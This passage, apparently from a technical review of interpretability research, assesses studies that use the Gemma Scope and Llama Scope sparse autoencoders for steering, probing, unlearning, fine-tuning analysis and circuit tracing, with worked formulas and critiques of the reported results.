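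Many of the remaining latents may matter for attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent's decoder direction would affect the next layer's attention heads. They found latents that focus a head's attention on a few targets or attract attention themselves, roles that a label based on text would not reveal. In each test, switching off the latents that focus attention changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as switching off matched latents.

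This method needs dictionary weights at every layer, but no further training, text or labels. The study uses the three models that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover in full.

### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers can also use a fixed dictionary to compare a model before and after further training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. Three were trained on 2,000 examples each, one on logical inference, one on school mathematics and one on responses to harmful requests. The fourth was trained on 50 examples of calling software tools. Chopra then encoded the activations of the original and fine-tuned models with the same Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at layers 7, 13 and 22.

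The table shows the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, and between the corresponding lists of latent activations in the dictionaries with 262K latents. A value of 1 means that the two vectors being compared point in the same direction.

| Training data | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
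| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning, but a cosine similarity of 0.960 is not a small change. For two vectors of equal length, it means their difference is 28% as long as either one. If most of an activation's length comes from an average shared by all tokens, a change of this size could be large compared with the part that varies between tokens. Thresholds can amplify it further, because a small shift can turn a latent on or off. Chopra does not compare the results with a random change of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop in latent similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

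To find out what had changed, Chopra extracted the main directions of difference between the two sets of activations and added each one to the original activations. Chopra then selected the directions that switched an unusually large number of latents on or off. For each of these directions, Chopra looked up Neuronpedia's labels for the ten latents it switched most often and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into seven categories. At layer 22, latents with code-related labels were the largest group after training on logical inference (40%) and on mathematics (25%), although neither task involves programming.

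These percentages represent only four of ten latents and five of twenty, and they depend on the labels and the width of the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, the share of latents categorized as unrelated concepts fell from 42.5% in the dictionary with 16K latents to 12% in the one with 262K.

Chopra's main claim about safety training has a more serious problem. The paper reports that training on harmful requests, unlike the other tasks, affected three times as many latents at layer 7 as at layer 22 (30 versus 10). But the analysis always takes ten latents per selected direction, so the ratio reflects only the number of directions selected, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

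Chopra, an independent researcher, had to train only four fine-tuned copies of a model. Gemma Scope 2 provided dictionaries for the exact model Chopra started from, in three widths at each layer, and Neuronpedia provided the labels.

### How latents are arranged

Researchers can also study a dictionary as a whole by looking at the angles between its directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B to examine whether latents that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions.

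They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of the 16K latents in a layer 12 dictionary fired in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents, they measured the association with the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{N\,n_{ij} - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\;n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of blocks, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which each latent fires, and $n_{ij}$ is the number in which both fire. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and fire together in 60, then $\phi = (1{,}000 \times 60 - 100 \times 100)/90{,}000 \approx 0.56$. If the latents were independent, $\phi$ would be near zero.

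Li and colleagues grouped the latents by how strongly their firing was associated, and separately by the angles between their decoder directions. The two groupings agreed by 954 standard deviations more than chance would predict. When the latents were split into three groups by co-firing, one group was most active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers.

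The result rules out a random arrangement, but the two groupings may still match only loosely, because with thousands of latents even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above chance. The way an SAE works also makes some agreement likely, since latents that read similar directions tend to respond to similar text. A comparison with a dictionary trained on artificial data would show how much of the pattern comes from the language model.

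The best-known part of the study concerns analogies. If a model represents "female" and "royal" as directions, then "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes among the dictionary's directions and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for single words, where differences in word length obscured the pattern. Clearer parallelograms appeared when they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Because this method uses the labels to choose the directions, some improvement is built in. The result also concerns the model's activations, so it doesn't show that the latents form parallelograms.

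On the largest scale, the directions in a dictionary are spread unevenly through the space. Li and colleagues measured how quickly the variance falls from the widest dimension to narrower ones, and found the steepest decline in the middle layers. The slope on a logarithmic scale was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. They could compare layers without training their own dictionaries because Gemma Scope has one for every layer. They suggested that the middle layers might compress information into fewer dimensions, but did not establish why these layers differ.

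Li and colleagues also question whether single latents are the best unit for studying a model, since groups of latents can be interpretable too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines concepts that vary continuously, which a group of latents may represent together.

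## Steering, classification and unlearning compared with simpler methods

A dictionary could also be useful to people who don't need to know how a language model works. Amplifying a latent might make the model write about a topic, and checking whether the latent fires might show when a conversation turns to that topic. Simpler methods can do both with a written prompt or a few dozen labelled examples, and in most direct comparisons they have done better than Gemma Scope's dictionaries.

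### Steering, clamping and probes

Steering with latent $j$ adds its direction $d_j$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_j.$$

Clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value $c$, decodes the result, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything except the clamped latent then cancels out:

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\,d_j$$

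Clamping therefore adds the same direction as steering, but the amount depends on how active the latent already is. In the worked example from the first section, the activation was $(2, 1)$, and the latent for French text had activation 2 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, while clamping to 3 gives $(2.6, 1.8)$.

A direction can also come from labelled examples. If $X^+$ contains activations from texts with a concept and $X^-$ contains activations from texts without it, the difference-of-means direction is

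$$w = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-} x.$$

A linear probe instead learns $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\text{sigmoid}(w\cdot x + b)$ predicts the probability that the concept is present. Researchers can classify a text by the dot product of $x$ with either direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to $x$.

A probe on SAE latents is a linear classifier whose inputs are the activations of $k$ latents, usually those whose average activation differs most between the two sets of examples. These latents contain no information that the original activation lacks. The probe can therefore do better than one trained on the original activation only if restricting it to a few meaningful latents keeps it from learning accidental patterns in the training examples.

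### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and 9B (layers 20 and 31). The 500 concepts for each layer were drawn from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. Half were answers to instructions in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had included the concept, and the rest were ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

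In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma bring the concept into its answers to ten general instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($r_1$), relevance to the instruction ($r_2$) and fluency ($r_3$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + 1/r_3},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

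In the detection test, each method had to identify texts containing the concept. Some texts without the concept deliberately used a related word in a different sense to mislead the method. The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counted as half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Steered better than the SAE |
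|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen on training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

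LoReFT and LoRA each train a small number of extra parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for Gemma to mention the concept.

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the answers steered with SAE latents scored zero. The difference-of-means direction did little better, with at least 76% of its answers scoring zero, and the linear probe's direction did worse. AxBench is therefore strong evidence that prompting and fine-tuning control these models better than SAE latents do, but much weaker evidence that other simple directions do. Clamping the latents instead of adding their directions lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088.

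Incorrect labels could explain part of the SAEs' poor results, since a mislabeled latent will fail a test on the concept its label names. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so better labels of this kind would close most of the detection gap but none of the steering gap. The detection scores warrant some caution, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

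### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the SAEs did badly because AxBench chose latents by the text that activates them, which says little about what they do to the output. They give each latent two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and take the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is approximately

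$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p.$$

Both scores were calculated for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few latents scored high on both. A latent at layer 8 with an input score of 0.82 fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

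Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
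| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but that figure compares the filtered latents with AxBench's published scores. Within their own experiment, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the difference was present before filtering. They suggest that it comes from a different sample of instructions or from unstable ratings. They also used a different judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

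AxBench also scored answers differently from Arad and colleagues. It took the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings, while they averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. For example, if one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 and another 0, 2 and 2, each scores zero under AxBench's method, but the averaged ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.2. Since Arad and colleagues did not rerun the other methods, their scores can't show that filtered latents steer as well as LoRA or ReFT-r1. They also report that the filtered latents reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score. The ratio to ReFT-r1's higher score is 86.7%.

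The filter also changes the task, because the filtered average covers only concepts whose latents passed, while prompting and fine-tuning were tested on all 500. The latent for a concept that someone wants to steer towards may have a low output score, so the filter would exclude it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) combined the output score with better labels. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent predicted a tag if it fired on more than a set share of a post's tokens. They scored each match by precision and recall, removed rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair, using 20 instructions instead of AxBench's ten. With these latents, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench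 but remained behind prompting.

This is good evidence that some Gemma Scope latents steer well, but not that a typical one does, because the procedure selects the best pairs from a large pool. The procedure also requires labelled text, which the difference-of-means method could use directly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these neighbours, which may be products of feature splitting.

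### Steering reasoning with Gemma Scope 2

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reversed AxBench's ranking of SAE latents and the difference of means. The researchers tried to make models reason step by step without asking them to. They identified the latents that changed most between prompts for a direct answer and prompts for reasoning, tested these one at a time on training problems, and kept those that improved accuracy. In the final test, they amplified a single latent, only at the first generated token.

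The table shows the percentage of GSM8K and BBH questions that two Gemma 3 chat models with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries answered correctly. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH here is a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Method | 4B, GSM8K | 4B, BBH | 12B, GSM8K | 12B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.4 | 59.6 | 18.2 | 86.4 |
| Direct answer, difference of means added | 16.2 | 59.6 | – | – |
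| Direct answer, one latent amplified | 74.0 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 95.6 |
| Prompt asking for reasoning | 78.1 | 50.0 | 92.7 | 95.2 |

Steering with a single latent made the 4B model reason, while steering with the difference of means did not. The comparison was uneven, however, because Zhenghao He and colleagues chose the latent, the layer and the strength by their results on validation problems. For the difference of means, they tuned only the strength and used the layer they had selected for the latent. The gap was also much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary from the company Goodfire, where the latent reached 73.3% on GSM8K, compared with 68.4% for the difference of means.

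Prompting still did better on GSM8K for both Gemma models, by 22 percentage points for the larger one. On BBH, amplifying the latent did better for the smaller model and about equally well for the larger. Amplifying the latent lowered the 4B model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 21.7%. Asking for reasoning lowered it less, to 26.2%. The experiment supports Arad and colleagues' advice to select latents by their effect on the output. But it doesn't show a practical need for the dictionary, because a short prompt can produce the same behavior.

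### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this by clamping latents to negative values. They used the biology part of WMDP, 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

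They began with an SAE they had trained themselves for the first-generation Gemma 2B. One latent fired on text about natural selection and adaptation, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With this latent clamped to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to about −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. The change worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options and barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text.

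A confident wrong answer does not clearly show that a model has lost the knowledge. We might expect a model that had forgotten the answer to guess, and one that always picked the same letter would be right in 6 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge remains available to anyone who can run the model without clamping.

For the larger test, Farrell and colleagues applied a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16K latents, from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, to the chat model. They discarded latents that fired on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on hazardous biology text, and selected the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever a selected latent fired, they replaced its activation with a fixed negative value. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous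 text while preserving them on other text.

The SAE method and RMU, a fine-tuning method, could lower accuracy on the biology questions by similar amounts. At a similar level of unlearning, the SAE method lowered accuracy more than RMU did on 300 unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing. But it seemed to raise the prediction loss on ordinary web text less, so which method is better depends partly on which side effect matters more. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the dictionaries or the interventions would have to improve before SAEs could compete with fine-tuning.

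To test whether the specific directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss on ordinary text more. In the first-generation model, random directions worked just as well, so the effect there may have come from recognizing biology text and then disrupting the model in any direction.

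*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that conditional clamping can succeed. Farrell and colleagues chose latents by the text that activates them, so choosing them by their effects might also help. Arad and colleagues' output score would not suit this purpose, though, because it measures whether a latent promotes certain words, not whether suppressing it removes knowledge.

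### Classifying text with scarce or faulty data

In AxBench, every classifier got clean, balanced examples, conditions in which an ordinary linear probe should do well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for harder conditions in which an SAE might help. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The input was Gemma 2 9B's activation at layer 20 on the last token of each text.

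Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K, 131K or about a million latents. For each task, they selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and then measured it on the test data. They did this once with only the standard classifiers and once with the SAE probes added. Reporting the best test score from the many SAE probes would have favored them, because some would do well by luck.

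With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the procedure selected them on up to 40 tasks.

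In another test, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. Because this made the validation labels unreliable too, the paper compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average. The paper replicated its core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

SAE probes generalized worse than logistic regression on many of the eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to recognize the phrase "living room". A single latent identified it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", omits this limitation.

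Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found the same effect. On 60 of their datasets, these SAE probes beat standard last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes restricted to the last token. When they added a standard probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising results disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

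These averages don't rule out an advantage on a particular task. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent's predictions often differed from the labels and appeared to be correct. By majority vote, three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the labelling errors, so researchers could have discovered the problem without an SAE.

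### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the Gemma Scope team published negative results. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They expected an ordinary probe to pick up accidental features of its training data, and a probe on a few meaningful latents to remain more accurate when the requests changed.

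To test this, they changed both the source of the requests and the disguises:

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Harmful ones from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful ones from AdvBench, harmless ones that look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-playing prompts | Two others |
| Harmless uses of harmful text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
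| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The last type of disguise makes the task harder because a request can contain dangerous words without asking for anything dangerous. A classifier that only detects such words would fail on these requests.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out requests of the same kind as the training data and 0.999 on new kinds. No single latent fit even the training data well. Probes on about five or more latents came close to the linear probe on the same kind of requests but did worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for this model were trained without chat responses, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

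Part of the problem was that Gemma Scope's reconstructions lose information. A linear probe trained on them did about 0.05 worse on the new requests than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also offer other explanations. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few features, or it might do so in a way the dictionary fails to capture. The dictionary could also contain latents for accidental patterns in the data, so a probe on a few latents might not select the right ones.

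The baseline AUROC of 0.999 left SAE probes practically no room to do better, so the test can't show whether SAEs would help on tasks where ordinary probes fail. Qwen-Scope's toxicity test can't show this either, because it didn't include an ordinary probe for comparison.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other topics, including how models change during training and how reasoning models work. They write that their own results would not have been enough for this decision, and that they also considered the negative results on steering, unlearning and probing from the other three groups. They were most worried that SAEs had rarely beaten good baselines on any practical task. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they expected to keep using them to investigate unexplained behavior.

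Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the decision. It included two changes that Smith and colleagues had tested in the same post: further training on chat responses and a penalty on frequently firing latents.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts these negative results but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. In steering, classification and unlearning, the researcher names a concept in advance and then acts on it. Prompts and labelled examples are well suited to this, but they are less useful when the researcher wants to know which concepts matter, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer could be a familiar concept such as surprise, but the researcher can't collect labelled examples of it before knowing which concept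 to label. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary supplies a long list of candidate concepts to test.

The two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite did not use the released suites. One group trained dictionaries on specific text collections, such as headlines and congressional speeches, to generate hypotheses about those texts. Anthropic trained its own dictionaries to study the internal computations of its own model. These examples support Peng and colleagues' general argument, but they don't show how well Gemma Scope or Llama Scope works for discovery.

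Simpler methods can also help reveal flaws in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's and found that one of the most useful latents activated mainly on punctuation. This exposed a flaw in the data, because the AI-written texts tended to end with a period and the human-written ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe required labels for the task, but the researchers didn't need to suspect punctuation beforehand.

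Smith and colleagues also used a latent, in their case one for question marks, to discover that their harmless requests included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE was trained on data that the SAE had helped improve. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but acknowledged Kantamneni and colleagues' evidence that simpler methods can find such flaws.

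A dictionary still has some practical advantages for this kind of work. A probe gives one direction, which may mix several patterns, while a dictionary can separate them into latents that often already have labels on Neuronpedia. Smith and colleagues also point out that the dictionary can come from a different model than the one someone plans to train or monitor. A researcher can run a dataset through Gemma 2, look for suspicious latents, and correct the data before using it with a larger model that has no dictionaries.

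## Tracing computations with released transcoders

Circuit tracing can explain what made a latent fire and how it affects the model's answer, which finding a latent for a concept doesn't do by itself. A circuit is a set of latents, or other parts of a model, and the connections through which they produce a behavior. Tracing a circuit requires a dictionary at every layer, because a path through a layer without a dictionary runs into a vector nobody can interpret. Lieberum and colleagues gave circuit analysis as a reason for covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and described it as scaling up a method others had tried on a much smaller model.

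### Sparse feature circuits

That method comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They treated every latent at every token as a node in the model's computation and measured how much each one mattered for a chosen output. In one example, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent is the change in $m$ when its activation $a$ on the first prompt takes the value it has on the second:

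$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\,\big|\,a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Measuring this exactly requires a separate run of the model for each latent. Marks and colleagues used gradients instead, which estimate the effects of many latents at once:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

If the gradient is 0.2 and the activation would fall from 3 to 1, the estimated effect is −0.4. Such estimates were inaccurate in the earliest layers, so the experiments used gradients at ten points between the two values.

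In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb on held-out sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is biased toward SAEs because some of their nodes are error terms, each a whole vector containing everything an SAE missed at one site. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely reduced the model's performance.

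Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender. A person read the latents in the circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. They wrote that the main obstacle to using larger models was training the dictionaries, and that they expected public releases to help.

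### Transcoders and skip connections

SAEs have a drawback for this work. A path from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later MLP's output passes through the MLP itself, which is nonlinear, so the effect of the first latent depends on everything else entering that MLP. A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the MLP. Its encoder $f$ has the same form as an SAE's, but it reads the MLP's normalized input $x$, and the decoder predicts the MLP's output $y$:

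$$\hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training a transcoder minimizes the error in predicting the MLP's output, $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$, instead of the error in reconstructing the input, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. A latent's encoder direction therefore describes what the MLP responds to, and its decoder direction describes what the MLP adds to the residual stream as a result.

A skip transcoder, the version with Gemma Scope 2's optional skip connection, has one more term:

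$$\hat{y}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

McDougall and colleagues hoped that this would also help with features that a model spreads over several layers. If an earlier latent adds direction $d$ to the residual stream, a later skip transcoder adds $W_{\text{skip}}\,d$ (ignoring normalization), so the stream then contains $d + W_{\text{skip}}\,d$ without any latent in the later layer having to fire.

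### The effect of one latent on another

Attention and normalization still make the path between two transcoder latents nonlinear. An attention head's output at token $i$ is a weighted sum over earlier tokens,

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix but the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the activations. Normalization divides a vector by its root mean square, which also depends on the activations.

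In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) run the model once on a prompt, record the attention weights and normalization divisors, and then treat them as constants. Attention becomes a fixed weighted sum, and normalization becomes division by a fixed number. They also add each transcoder's error, $y - \hat{y}$, as a constant vector, so the resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

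The pre-activation of a latent $t$ is now a sum of separate contributions. The contribution from an earlier latent $s$ is one edge of an attribution graph:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder direction, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the layer and token of $s$ affects the input to $t$. It includes paths along the residual stream and through attention and skip connections, but not through other latents, which have their own edges.

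For a small example, let the residual stream have two numbers. A latent for Texas fires on the token "Dallas", and a later latent at the prompt's last token promotes the answer "Austin". The second latent has encoder direction $(1, 2)$ and no bias, and the normalization divisor at its input is 2. One attention head copies the Texas direction to the last token unchanged, with a weight of 0.4. Suppose four sources make up the whole input:

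| Source | Activation | Vector | Route | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for capitals, last token | 3 | (1, 0) | Residual stream | 3 × 1 / 2 = 1.5 |
| Latent for Texas, on "Dallas" | 5 | (0, 1) | Attention, weight 0.4 | 5 × 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 2.0 |
| Embedding of the last token | – | (−0.2, 0.2) | Residual stream | (−0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.1 |
| Transcoder error, last token | – | (−0.8, −0.2) | Residual stream | (−0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.6 |

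The edges add up to a pre-activation of 3.0, and the Texas latent contributes the most.

This description is only local. In the same example, the graph predicts that doubling the Texas latent's activation would raise the pre-activation from 3.0 to 5.0. In the actual model, the vector at the last token would change from $(2, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$ and its root mean square from 2 to about 3.16, so the pre-activation would rise only to about 3.16. The example exaggerates the problem because one latent supplies so much of a two-number vector. But Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the direction of an intervention's effects much better than the size, and they suspect frozen normalization is the reason.

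### From edges to a readable graph

A full attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the transcoder errors and the likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the method ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node to add up to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence over paths of every length is

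$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, the absolute values of the edges add up to 4.2, so the error accounts for $0.6/4.2$, or about 14%, of the direct influence on the "Austin" latent. The replacement score measures, across the whole graph, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than error nodes. A similar measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit to nodes that errors only partly explain.

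Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 for completeness, while a more cautious setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for circuit tracing, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. The library requires only a prompt, a model and a transcoder for each of the model's MLPs. For Gemma 2 2B, it used the 26 transcoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Hanna and colleagues had to train their own transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

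People without programming skills could use the same method on Neuronpedia's website. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations reported in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* that users had generated over 7,000 graphs there. Lin (2025) announced this joint report in August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

### From Dallas to Austin

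The best-known public graph is for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists it under Gemma Scope's transcoders with 16K latents. Hanna and colleagues read the latents' strongest examples and grouped those with similar roles:

| Token | Group | Latents | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | Capitals | 5 | 1 to 15 |
| "state" | States | 2 | 0 and 6 |
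| "Dallas" | Texas | 6 | 4 to 20 |
| "is" | Capital cities, or naming one | 4 | 7 to 21 |

The graph suggests that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to produce "Austin".

To test this, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found a corresponding group for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas latents multiplied by −4 and the California latents set to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. (The published chart of these probabilities has a slightly reworded prompt.)

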